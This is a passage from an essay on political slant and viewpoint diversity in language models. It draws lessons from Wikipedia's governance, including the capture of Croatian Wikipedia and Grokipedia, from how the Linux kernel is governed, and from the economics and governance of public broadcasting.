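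Later training stages can still bring models closer together. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference training, and then to 0.164. Ai2 post-trained both models, starting from its own base model for Olmo 3 and from Meta's for Tülu 3. The shared post-training recipe seems to have narrowed the gap.

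### Why the models may be alike

Shared web text is the simplest explanation for the models' common political direction, but they need not have been trained on the same files, since the stances matched even in corpora that did not overlap. Those corpora were all written by people who write in English online, above all in professional and academic English. This would explain why base models already lean the same way. Models trained mostly on other languages would then be expected to vary more, but this can't be tested in an English-only study.

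Barmettler argues that pretraining text is unlikely to be the cause, because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German. This similarity would be stronger evidence if Chinese developers used very different German text, but they may well train on much the same public web pages.

Synthetic data better explains assistants' manner and how strongly they express some views. Models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote many of Olmo's example answers, and those answers lean further left than any of the pretraining corpora. This lean may come more from safety training than from party politics. In the example answers for the earlier OLMo 2, 58 per cent of the stances that Ceron and colleagues' classifier detected concerned civil rights, minorities and equality (1,466 supportive and 43 opposed), compared with 24 per cent in the Pile. A polite refusal to write a racist joke would add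 to the supportive count without expressing a view on issues such as taxes.

None of these studies measures the opinions of the people who build models. Researchers move between institutions, including from EleutherAI and Ai2 to companies, and they read the same papers. But similarities among staff seem unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.997 between the Pile and RefinedWeb, whose builders chose web pages for quality rather than politics. Staff probably matter more in post-training, since Nous's version of a Qwen base model is far less likely to refuse requests than Alibaba's.

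Models may also converge because some answers are easier to defend to a large and varied public. Condemning cruelty is easier to defend to such a public than insisting on loyalty to a particular group, which fits Kirgis's results. Caution about specific proposals may also be easier to defend, which would fit the referendum results. But this account does not explain a lean in base models, which nobody has trained to give defensible answers, and it does not fit well with Grok's rejection of almost every proposal.

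The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which English web text sets the direction of a model's values and company-written answers and safety training strengthen it on some subjects. Noncommercial builders have mostly adopted both influences, so their models would be expected to have similar values regardless of who governs the organization.

Measuring *G* directly would not be expensive. Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all come in versions with about 30 billion parameters, and Apertus, Llama and Qwen have versions with about 8 billion. Researchers could ask them all the same questions in several languages and many wordings, let them answer freely, and collect answers from people for comparison. Testing the base models too would show whether any difference came from the pretraining text or from post-training.

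## Wikipedia: what volunteer governance did to viewpoint diversity

No volunteer community has run a language model long enough to show how its rules affect the range of views people read. But volunteers have been writing Wikipedia for 25 years, and researchers have measured the political slant of thousands of its articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, runs the servers but leaves almost all decisions about the text to unpaid editors.

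### Many editors, one article

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but people who disagree about a topic have to work on the same article. The neutral point of view policy requires them to cover every significant view fairly and give more space to views more prominent in reliable sources, which editors call "due weight". Editors must also be able to support what they write with a published source. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first year, explains in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that a dispute pushes editors to look for better sources. They then try to reach consensus in public, much as BigScience's working groups did.

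In one dispute over gun control, neither side persuaded the other, but they agreed on how to word each position. The resulting article is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, because it presents several views in one text. A reader who thinks the editors got the balance wrong can't switch to a second Wikipedia article on gun control.

Wikipedia could have had several articles on each topic. Co-founder Larry Sanger recalls in *Enable competing articles* that a colleague wanted this for Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. Sanger and co-founder Jimmy Wales decided against it because they had too few writers.

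### Slant compared with Britannica

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compares 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with articles on the same topics in the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Greenstein and Zhu downloaded both sets in June 2012 and counted phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. An article's slant is negative if its wording is closer to the Democrats' and positive if it is closer to the Republicans'. Its bias is the size of its slant, ignoring the sign. Two articles with slants of −0.2 and 0.2 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2, so an encyclopedia can be balanced overall even if many of its articles are one-sided.

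Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned towards the Democrats, but Wikipedia leaned further and had more bias. Much of the difference came from Wikipedia's longer articles, which had more room for partisan phrases. They averaged 4,113 words, compared with 1,778 for Britannica's. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. The slant differed significantly in only 4 of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

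Articles with more revisions were closer to neutral. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of 0.02. An article that doubles in length would therefore need about four times as many revisions to keep its bias from rising. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, which Greenstein and Zhu say was still too few to remove its bias.

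These figures compare different articles at one moment, so they can't show that revision made any particular article more neutral. Wikipedia's own article on its ideological bias describes an earlier study by Greenstein and Zhu, which found that revision hardly changed the slant of existing articles and that the average became more balanced because newer articles expressed opposing views. This kind of balance would help someone who reads widely more than someone who looks up one topic.

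### Politically mixed groups of editors

A few people can write most of a Wikipedia article. Greenstein and Zhu cite research on the article about the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, where the most active tenth of contributors wrote more than 60 per cent of the text and 69 per cent made only one or two edits. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, describe concerns that editors are disproportionately Western, young, white and male, and that people like them wrote many of the sources they cite.

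Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, tested whether politically mixed groups of editors write better articles. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. The score is a rough guide to an editor's politics, since someone may edit an article about conservatism to criticise it. Among 28 editors who answered a survey, the scores correlated only 0.35 with party identification.

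The researchers measured how mixed a group was by the variance of its members' scores. Four editors who all score 0 have a variance of 0, while two at −0.5 and two at 0.5 have the same average but a variance of 0.25. Software then graded the articles on a six-level quality scale.

Articles written by more mixed groups had higher grades. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. One unit is the difference between a group with identical scores and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by only about 12 per cent.

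Shi and colleagues also studied the pages where editors discuss each article. The most mixed third of groups used a 23.4 per cent more varied vocabulary than the least mixed third, but discussed a 5.6 per cent narrower range of subjects. Mixed groups argued more, but had fewer hostile outbursts and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. The rules seem to help opponents work together. However, the software graded articles for quality rather than neutrality, and a thorough article can still favour one side.

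### Different languages, different accounts

Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions are a closer parallel to pluralism between models. They share a few basic principles, but each community writes and enforces its own detailed rules and chooses its own administrators, who can block other editors.

These communities sometimes give very different accounts of the same event. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes research on articles about Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army murdered thousands of Bosniaks in 1995. The Dutch article focused on the fall of the town, which Dutch UN troops had been protecting. The English one called the killings a massacre, while the Croatian and Bosnian ones called them genocide. An early Serbian version played the killings down, and editors later repeatedly undid each other's changes to the article.

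Separate communities can therefore produce more than one account, but few readers benefit from the variety. Someone who reads only Dutch still gets one article about Srebrenica. Some differences are also not worth having, since a version that plays down mass murder misleads its readers.

### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can understand one another, and Wikipedia has an edition for each language as well as an older one in Serbo-Croatian. Kharazian and colleagues give these monthly averages for the years since 2016:

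| Edition | Active editors | Devices used to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million |

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia, used it to spread far-right views, and blocked or banned editors who objected. Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates, which made it look neutral but broke Wikipedia's rule on due weight.

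A small community was not enough to cause a takeover. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had about a quarter as many editors as the edition that was taken over, and nobody captured them. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them editors or administrators, and concluded that these two editions were less attractive targets. They had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one appealed to people who were tired of nationalist arguments.

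The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one, but its founders had shared power early. One of them recalled making people administrators after a month of editing, and letting them appoint others after two months. On the Croatian edition, one man was for a time almost the only active user who could appoint administrators. According to an interviewee, another administrator gave friends important positions, including two with access to the technical data used to detect fake accounts. One of those friends later fabricated some of this data to clear himself.

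Editors had been complaining since about 2007, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, *The Signpost*. Volunteers did most of the work of removing the group, and in November 2020 they banned its leader from every Wikimedia site. The Foundation then commissioned a report from an outside expert, which described the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. A senior Foundation official admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not properly understood some of the risks.

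The expert recommended rebuilding the Croatian edition's governance, choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and considering a full merger into the Serbo-Croatian edition. The expert argued that separate editions had let people sort themselves by viewpoint, so each edition lacked the disagreement that usually keeps articles balanced. A merger would restore some of that disagreement, but it would leave readers with one account instead of several.

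Sharing power early may not have protected the Serbian edition permanently. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Foundation banned a group of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all its sites. A community can also come under pressure from outside. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia and removed 12 others' administrator rights, according to *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). The Foundation said that some people had joined communities to gain access and advance an agenda, and that outside groups could exploit or harm members who were already trusted.

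### Sanger's case for competing articles

Sanger has changed his mind about allowing only one article per topic. In September 2025 he published nine proposals for reforming Wikipedia. The first, as reproduced in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, would end decisions by consensus, because he thinks dominant editors use the word to silence people who disagree. The second would allow competing articles, each with a declared framework stating its audience, acceptable sources and the range of opinions it treats as respectable.

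His examples include Catholic, Sunni, French and strictly neutral frameworks. New articles would start as hidden drafts and become public once they met certain standards, which might include differing from existing articles by at least 25 per cent and earning good ratings from a varied group of people. Each article would have to be neutral within its own framework, but its creator could decide who edited it.

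Sanger's best example is Wikipedia's article "Yahweh", which describes a weather and war god of the ancient Levant. Jews and Christians worship Yahweh today, but when people want to add Jewish or Christian perspectives, editors send them to other articles, such as "God in Judaism". By choosing an article's sources and scope, editors can leave out how billions of people understand its subject, even if every sentence has a respectable citation.

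Competing articles would give these readers a choice they now lack. But if an article's founder could exclude opponents, the article could lose the disagreement that seems to improve articles, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. Sanger also suggests a Chinese framework shaped partly by official state ideology, and a government could use such a framework to publish its own version of events under Wikipedia's name. He argues that the shortage of writers is over, but Greenstein and Zhu found that most articles get too little revision to become neutral. Having several versions of each article would spread editors' attention more thinly.

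Sanger has already tried to attract writers elsewhere. Citizendium, which he launched in 2006, has a little over 16,000 articles, according to Beutler Ink's *Breakin' up*.

In 2026 he proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group within Wikipedia. He wanted to expand the range of acceptable sources and make the site fairer to conservatives and to some Hindus, Christians and Jews, among others. Wikipedia's editors banned him on 22 June. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors accused him of canvassing, or trying to sway a discussion by recruiting supporters from among his 90,000 followers on X. They also thought he was not there to build an encyclopedia, and many feared he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities.

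Sanger denies this. He told Bandler (*Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, 2026) that he had shared a link without telling anyone to take his side, and that a "mob" had expelled him without formal charges. Some editors wanted a narrower penalty, and one wrote that he had been punished for what others imagined he might do.

The rule against canvassing helps stop organised groups from taking over a discussion. It also makes it harder for people who feel excluded to work together to change Wikipedia, because experienced editors can see a sudden crowd of newcomers as an attack.

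### Pressure from politicians

Wikipedia's disputes matter more to politicians now that chatbots repeat its content. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, called the article "Gaza genocide" one of the worst he had seen in a long time. He wanted it to begin by explaining that governments and legal bodies disagreed about the term, instead of stating as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that Wales's intervention caused an uproar among editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence. One of them replied that Wales "is just an editor".

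Volunteers' independence from Jimmy Wales does not show whether the article is neutral. According to The Signpost (2026), Shlomit Aharoni Lir alleged a wider bias against Israel in a 2024 report for the World Jewish Congress, and the Wikimedia Foundation replied that the report made unsubstantiated claims.

In the United States, the Trump administration and several prominent Republicans have attacked Wikipedia as biased. Newsradio WOOD's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) lists the House Oversight Committee among those investigating. Politicians can put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, even though they can't dictate what its articles say. The Signpost reported in July 2026 that the Foundation's head, Bernadette Meehan, has asked how to "keep this project alive".

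### Grokipedia: a company's rival version

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a competitor to Wikipedia with articles written by its chatbot, Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the first release relied heavily on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were longer and had more citations than Wikipedia's, but more of those citations led to questionable sources. Some led to earlier conversations with Grok itself.

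Vlahos and colleagues summarise an earlier study that found that Wikipedia and Grokipedia both mostly framed topics in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Other work they cite found that the two differed most on political and controversial topics, where Grokipedia also used more unreliable sources. Vlahos and colleagues compared 1,394 pairs of articles, far more than the 6 and 395 in two earlier studies of political ideology. They used language models as judges, which makes a comparison of this size practical, but a left-leaning model may rate left-leaning text as neutral.

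Outsiders have little control over Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites a report by Renée DiResta and R. E. Robertson that the site stopped reviewing edits in April without telling anyone. Still, a company gave English readers a second account of political topics, which Wikipedia's volunteers had chosen not to offer, although much of that account began as the volunteers' work.

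### What model builders can take from this

A community that builds one model is much like Wikipedia's editors, because all its members contribute to a single product. Recruiting people who disagree and giving them rules for settling disputes would probably make the model's answers more balanced, but everyone would still get the same model. If many communities each built their own, there would be more variety, but a few determined people could take over some of the smaller communities. On Wikipedia, anyone can read the edit history, and the Foundation can ban people who abuse their power. A community with its own model would need to publish its training data and give someone outside the leadership the authority to remove its leaders.

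## Linux and public broadcasting: two other noncommercial precedents

Wikipedia gives its readers one article per topic. Linux developers also share a single product, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that divides a computer's processor time, memory and storage among programs. But other people have built hundreds of different operating systems on it. Linus Torvalds started Linux as a student in Helsinki in 1991, and it now runs most web servers and every Android phone. Public broadcasting is an older precedent, and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether it gives audiences more variety than competing companies would.

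### How a change gets into the kernel

Torvalds is the only person who can add code to the official kernel, but he chooses very little of it himself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, a developer usually posts a patch, or proposed change, to a public mailing list, where other developers criticise it. If the maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the code. Torvalds then takes in batches of patches from senior maintainers. He directly picked only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in a 2011 release.

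Linux development depends on trust. Developers don't elect Torvalds or vote on patches. This works partly because developers can test many of their disagreements. If a patch makes computers crash or run more slowly, someone can measure the damage, and maintainers quickly reverse changes that break something that used to work. People who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion have no comparable test.

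Reviewing Linux patches now seems harder than getting people to write them. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, reports that a record 3,021 developers contributed to the October release, 807 of them for the first time. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, said the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that a third to a half of the networking patches prepared for the release looked like low-priority fixes and tidying made with AI.

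### Who writes the code and who approves it

Companies pay for most kernel work. LWN, a news site that follows Linux development, traced changes in the 7.0 release of April 2026 to 225 employers. Intel's staff wrote 10.8 per cent of the changes, Google's 7.5, AMD's 6.6 and Red Hat's 6.5. People working independently wrote 4.2 per cent, and LWN could not identify an employer for another 11.7 per cent. Even if volunteers wrote all of those, paid developers wrote about 84 per cent of the changes.

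A company can also employ the maintainers who approve other people's patches. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted both kinds of work for the previous release:

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of approvals by someone other than the author |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
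| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Meta's engineers wrote few of the changes to the Linux kernel but approved more of them than any other company's. Meta would still struggle to turn the kernel against its rivals, because their engineers hold many of the other maintainer positions and would notice. A company can more easily harm the kernel by withdrawing its engineers. When Intel cut jobs in 2025, several drivers (the code that operates particular hardware) lost their maintainers.

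Linux has developers employed by many companies, which is an advantage over BigScience, which relied on Hugging Face for much of its staff. It would be hard to recruit a similar group of companies to build a shared language model. Intel and AMD need a kernel that runs on their chips and don't sell one, whereas OpenAI and Google would be paying for a competitor to their own products.

### One kernel under hundreds of systems

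Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, lets anyone use, change and sell the kernel. Anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. Thousands of contributors own the copyright in their parts of the kernel, so no company can switch it to a more restrictive licence on its own, as Alibaba could do with its next Qwen model.

Developers who dislike a decision can also fork the project, which means starting a separate version from a copy. They sometimes do this over values. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) describes two forks of the text editor Vim whose makers wanted to avoid code written by language models.

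Copying the kernel itself takes minutes, but maintaining a fork takes continuing work. The official version takes in more than 14,000 changes every two or three months, and a fork that doesn't incorporate them soon lacks security fixes and support for new hardware. Google let Android's kernel diverge from the official one and then spent years moving many of its changes back. Even so, the possibility of a fork gives maintainers a reason to listen to people who disagree with them.

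Most of the variety in Linux comes from distributions, which are complete operating systems that combine much the same kernel with different software. About 1,000 volunteers run Debian and elect a leader every year, while Red Hat sells its distribution to businesses. Ubuntu Christian Edition came with Bible-study programs and a web filter, and Sabily, a version for Muslims, had tools for prayer times and studying the Quran. North Korea's Red Star OS secretly marks files, which could help officials trace who has shared them.

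Developers build fine-tuned models on a base model much as they build Linux distributions on the kernel, but a base model, unlike the kernel, can have political leanings. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant. Qwen is already the common base for many new derivatives, although one company controls it. The makers of Ubuntu Christian Edition could replace nearly everything their users saw, whereas a church that fine-tunes Qwen also inherits the model's moral leanings.

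Improvements don't return to the shared layer as they do in Linux, either. A distribution that fixes a kernel bug can send the maintainers a patch of a few lines to read, but a fine-tuner may change billions of parameters at once, which nobody can review one by one. A community that wanted to govern a base model the way Linux is governed would probably have to review proposed training documents and tests, then wait for the next training run to see their effect.

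### The removal of Russian maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel developers, removed 11 Russian programmers from the list of maintainers. The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* quotes his vague explanation, "various compliance requirements."

James Bottomley (2024), another long-standing developer, later apologised to one of the removed maintainers and explained that, on legal advice, a maintainer could not work for a company on the US Treasury's sanctions list or for one that a listed company owned or controlled. Much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, so the project could not ignore American law. Bottomley hoped that removing the maintainers would satisfy the Treasury without the project also having to delete their past work. heise online's *Dismissed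 Linux maintainers* adds that they could return if they proved their employer was not on the list, so the rule did not apply to Russians as such.

When someone asked whom he was speaking for, Bottomley answered, "It's Linux, so no official capacity at all." He was passing on the views of several people he thought it unfair to name. Two months later, a commenter on LWN was still waiting for a public explanation and wrote that the reasons had apparently come up at an invitation-only meeting (geert, 2024, *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*). In January 2025 the Linux Foundation, the industry-funded American nonprofit that employs Torvalds, published general guidance, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*. Informal governance had worked well for judging patches, but the people who lost their positions had nobody to appeal to.

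Other projects went further. The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025) reports that OpenTofu, a tool for managing cloud computers, barred all Russian developers from contributing. The software executive Dan Lorenc replied to such concerns that the people excluded "can always fork". Sanctions don't remove the copies they already have, so they could do this, but a fork by 11 people would lack the thousands of developers who made the original valuable. Someone excluded from work on Olmo would likewise keep the weights and the data but lose access to Ai2's chips and engineers.

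### Steiner's three stations

Linux comes in many versions because anyone can build on the kernel. Early broadcasters had only a few frequencies, and in 1952 the economist Peter Steiner argued that competition for listeners could lead stations to waste those frequencies on near-identical programmes. His argument was about radio but applies equally to television.

Imagine 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 want programme A, 200 want B and 100 want C. Stations earn money from advertising, so each wants as many viewers as possible, and stations that show the same type of programme share its audience equally. If they enter the market one at a time, each faces this choice:

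| New station | Viewers if it shows A | If it shows B | If it shows C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 700 | 200 | 100 | A |
| Second | 350 | 200 | 100 | A |
| Third | 233 | 200 | 100 | A |
| Fourth | 175 | 200 | 100 | B |
| Fifth | 175 | 100 | 100 | A |
| Sixth | 140 | 100 | 100 | A |
| Seventh | 117 | 100 | 100 | A |
| Eighth | 100 | 100 | 100 | Any |

If three stations compete, all of them show A, and 300 of the 1,000 viewers have nothing they want to watch. A single owner of all three gains nothing by taking viewers from itself, so it shows A, B and C and reaches everyone. Competition eventually serves the smallest group too, but its program, C, is guaranteed to appear only when there are ten stations.

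Steiner assumed that viewers switch off if they can't have their favourite type of programme. Jack Beebe relaxed this assumption in 1977. If the people who prefer B and C will put up with A, a single owner can show A on one station, keep all 1,000 viewers and avoid paying for the other programmes. Competing stations may then offer more variety than the monopoly. Steiner also assumed that every programme costs the same, but expensive programmes for small audiences are the least likely to survive on advertising.

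Subscriptions change the result because a small group can pay more for programmes it values highly. If C's 100 viewers would each pay $5 and A's viewers only $1, a station showing C earns $500 and a third station showing A earns $233. Michael Spence and Bruce Owen showed in 1977 that direct payment by viewers reduces the bias against minority tastes but doesn't eliminate it. A station that charges everyone the same price can't collect the full amount its keenest viewers would pay, so some programmes that are worth more to viewers than they cost to make don't get made.

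Adding television channels doesn't always improve quality or variety. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models commercial broadcasters that choose both the type and the quality of their programmes, and shows that more competitors may lead to lower quality. Richard van der Wurff and Jan van Cuilenburg studied Dutch television in the 1990s and found that moderate competition increased programme variety, but that variety fell after several more commercial channels arrived.

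In 1996 Congress relaxed its limits on the ownership of American radio stations, which allowed researchers to test the monopoly half of the argument. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel compared 243 local markets before and after the change. Where mergers concentrated ownership, fewer new stations opened, but there were more formats relative to the number of stations. Andrew Sweeting later studied the songs that music stations played and found that owners made their own stations less alike, but those stations became more like their competitors', and overall variety did not rise.

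Chatbots don't depend on scarce broadcast frequencies, and a single model can give different users different answers. A company with one steerable model therefore resembles Steiner's single owner, since it could offer A, B and C through three system prompts. Beebe's objection also applies. If Catholics, libertarians and trade unionists will all accept the same cautious assistant, the company has little reason to build anything else for them.

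### Three ways to govern a public broadcaster

Germany originally gave public broadcasters a monopoly because frequencies were scarce, and the monopoly lasted until the mid-1980s. Christina Holtz-Bacha explains that broadcasting councils were supposed to secure diversity inside the system, with seats for the main groups in society, such as churches, unions, employers and political parties. A council supervises programmes and elects the broadcaster's director, and its members must act for the public as a whole. The Federal Constitutional Court said in its *Judgment of the First Panel of 5 February 1991* that the councils exist to secure diversity of opinion "rather than to represent organized interests or opinions".

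Politicians still used their seats to exert influence. In 2009 the director of ZDF, one of Germany's two national public broadcasters, wanted to keep Nikolaus Brender as editor-in-chief but didn't get the nine votes he needed from the 14-member board. Opponents on the board cited falling ratings, but many people believed the real reason was Brender's resistance to political pressure. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, had led the campaign against Brender.

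Two states governed by the Social Democrats challenged the rules for the boards of the German public broadcaster ZDF, where about 44 per cent of members had links to government or parties. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered ZDF to reduce that share to a third, as DW's *Court* (2014) reports. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* also requires lawmakers to include smaller groups in rotation, along with perspectives that no organisation represents. The television council that followed had 60 members instead of 77, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*. It now includes representatives of Muslims and of speakers of regional and minority languages.

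A council like this could supervise a public model. Unlike the residents surveyed about the Apertus charter, its members would have standing authority and could choose the person in charge. Someone would still have to decide which groups deserve seats, and established organisations with offices and spokespeople are better placed to argue for one.

The BBC relies more on a duty than on representation. Its royal charter sets its mission, which includes "serving all audiences", and requires impartial news. The regulator Ofcom can rule that a programme broke the impartiality rules. Impartiality doesn't mean giving every view equal time, and a 2011 review for the BBC criticised it for giving too much attention to fringe opinions on some scientific subjects. The duty is close to Overton pluralism because the BBC also has to judge which views are reasonable.

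Ministers have some influence over the BBC because they choose its chair, help set the licence fee that households pay, and negotiate a new charter about once a decade, with the current one expiring at the end of 2027. The BBC's duty to be impartial gives critics a standard to hold it to. In November 2025 its director-general and head of news resigned after a leaked memo criticised, among other things, the BBC's editing of a speech by Donald Trump.

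American public media had a legal duty to be balanced, but its funding was much less protected. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to stations without letting officials choose the programmes. The system included more than 1,500 local stations, according to CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026). The CPB was a private nonprofit, but Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025) reports that all its money came from the federal government. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress took back the $1.07 billion it had approved for the next two years.

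The board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) voted unanimously in December to dissolve the organisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). It could have kept the CPB in existence without funding in the hope that conditions would improve, but The Desk's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting disbands after Congress pulls funding* (2026) reports that the CPB thought this would expose it to political misuse and legal risks.

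Most stations survived because they also raised money from viewers, listeners and local sponsors. Cord Cutters News' *Just 6 PBS Stations Have Shut Down Or Dropped PBS Programming* reports that six of about 330 television stations closed or dropped PBS programming, though many others cut staff and programmes. Federal money had supplied 10 to 50 per cent of the budget at many small and rural stations, and sometimes more, so the cuts did the most harm where there were fewest alternatives.

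German public broadcasters have a protection for their funding that Ai2 and Apertus lack. An independent commission works out how much money the broadcasters need, and every household pays a monthly contribution. After the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent increase in the contribution, the Constitutional Court imposed it in 2021.

### Do public broadcasters carry a wider range of views?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it compares the balance of news without a clear standard for the right balance. In 2005 Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo scored American news outlets by the think tanks they cited. An outlet scored closer to 100 if it mostly cited groups that liberal members of Congress cited in speeches, and closer to 0 if it mostly cited groups that conservative members cited. The average voter scored about 50. Public television's *NewsHour* scored 55.8, among the most centrist,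 and National Public Radio's morning programme scored 66.3. Commercial outlets ranged from 35.4 for the *Washington Times* to 85.1 for the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal*.

So the two public programmes fell well within the commercial range, and a listener could not have guessed an outlet's slant from its ownership. The method has a weakness, since a reporter may cite a think tank for its data or to criticise it. Staff are another possible source of slant. In 2024 Uri Berliner, then an editor at National Public Radio, wrote that he had found 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans in its Washington newsroom. His colleagues disputed the count, and party registration doesn't show what someone broadcasts, but a duty to be balanced does not by itself produce a politically mixed staff.

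German results are similar. Marcus Maurer and colleagues at the University of Mainz compared public news programmes with dozens of private outlets over three months of 2023, recording which parties, subjects and positions appeared. Public news was about as varied as private news. Both gave somewhat more coverage to socially liberal and pro-welfare positions than to conservative and free-market ones.

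Cardiff University researchers studied the BBC's coverage of immigration, religion and the European Union in 2007 and 2012, and found that it tilted towards whoever was in power. In 2007 the Labour prime minister, Gordon Brown, appeared 47 times and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, 26 times. In 2012 Cameron, by then prime minister, appeared 53 times and Labour's leader, Ed Miliband, 15 times. Governments make more news than oppositions, which explains some of the gap but doesn't obviously explain why it nearly doubled.

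Direct political control has much larger effects. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight studied Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won the 2001 election. Using measurements of politicians' speaking time and surveys of viewers, they found that news on the main public channel moved to the right. Some left-leaning viewers switched to RAI's third channel, which the left still controlled. Italian parties had long divided the channels among themselves, which was hardly impartial but kept one election from changing all of them.

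Chris Hanretty (2011) used data on 36 public broadcasters to study what protects their independence. One of his measures was how often the chief executive left soon after a change of government. A broadcaster where this happened after three of five changes was probably not very independent. Broadcasters with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice, but laws can change. In 2015, Poland's ruling party passed a law that let a minister appoint the heads of public television, and international election observers later criticised the channel's open support for the government.

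Audiences can easily tell when a government has taken control of a public broadcaster. But if a government pressed a public model's staff to alter a few thousand preference pairs, users might not notice for months. Full openness would help, because outsiders could compare the new training data with the old, and anyone could keep using the earlier version.

### Paying for a public model

A television programme costs the same to broadcast whether a thousand people watch or a million. Copying model weights also costs very little, but every answer uses computing time, so a public chatbot's budget would have to grow with its audience. Linux doesn't have this problem because people run it on their own computers. They can do the same with a small model, but few own a machine that can run the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus.

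Training, on the other hand, is cheap by the standards of broadcasting. Congress took back about $535 million a year from the CPB. Ai2 estimates that a training run like Olmo 3's costs $2.75 million, excluding staff and most experiments, so a year of that money would pay for almost 200 such runs. A country that can afford public television could probably afford several base models of that size.

Dutch public broadcasting divided airtime among groups with different beliefs. Catholics, Protestants and socialists founded their own broadcasting associations in the 1920s, and the state later paid them to make programmes for shared public channels. For decades, associations with more members received more airtime. A similar scheme for AI could give computing time to a union federation, a church and a university, and let each choose its own training data and example answers. Small groups would still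 need a guaranteed minimum of computing time. Swiss law gives Romansh speakers a similar guarantee in broadcasting by requiring the national broadcaster to serve them, whatever the size of the audience. The Apertus team chose to cover Romansh, but no similar law appears to stop it from dropping the language if it wants to use the capacity for something else in the next model.
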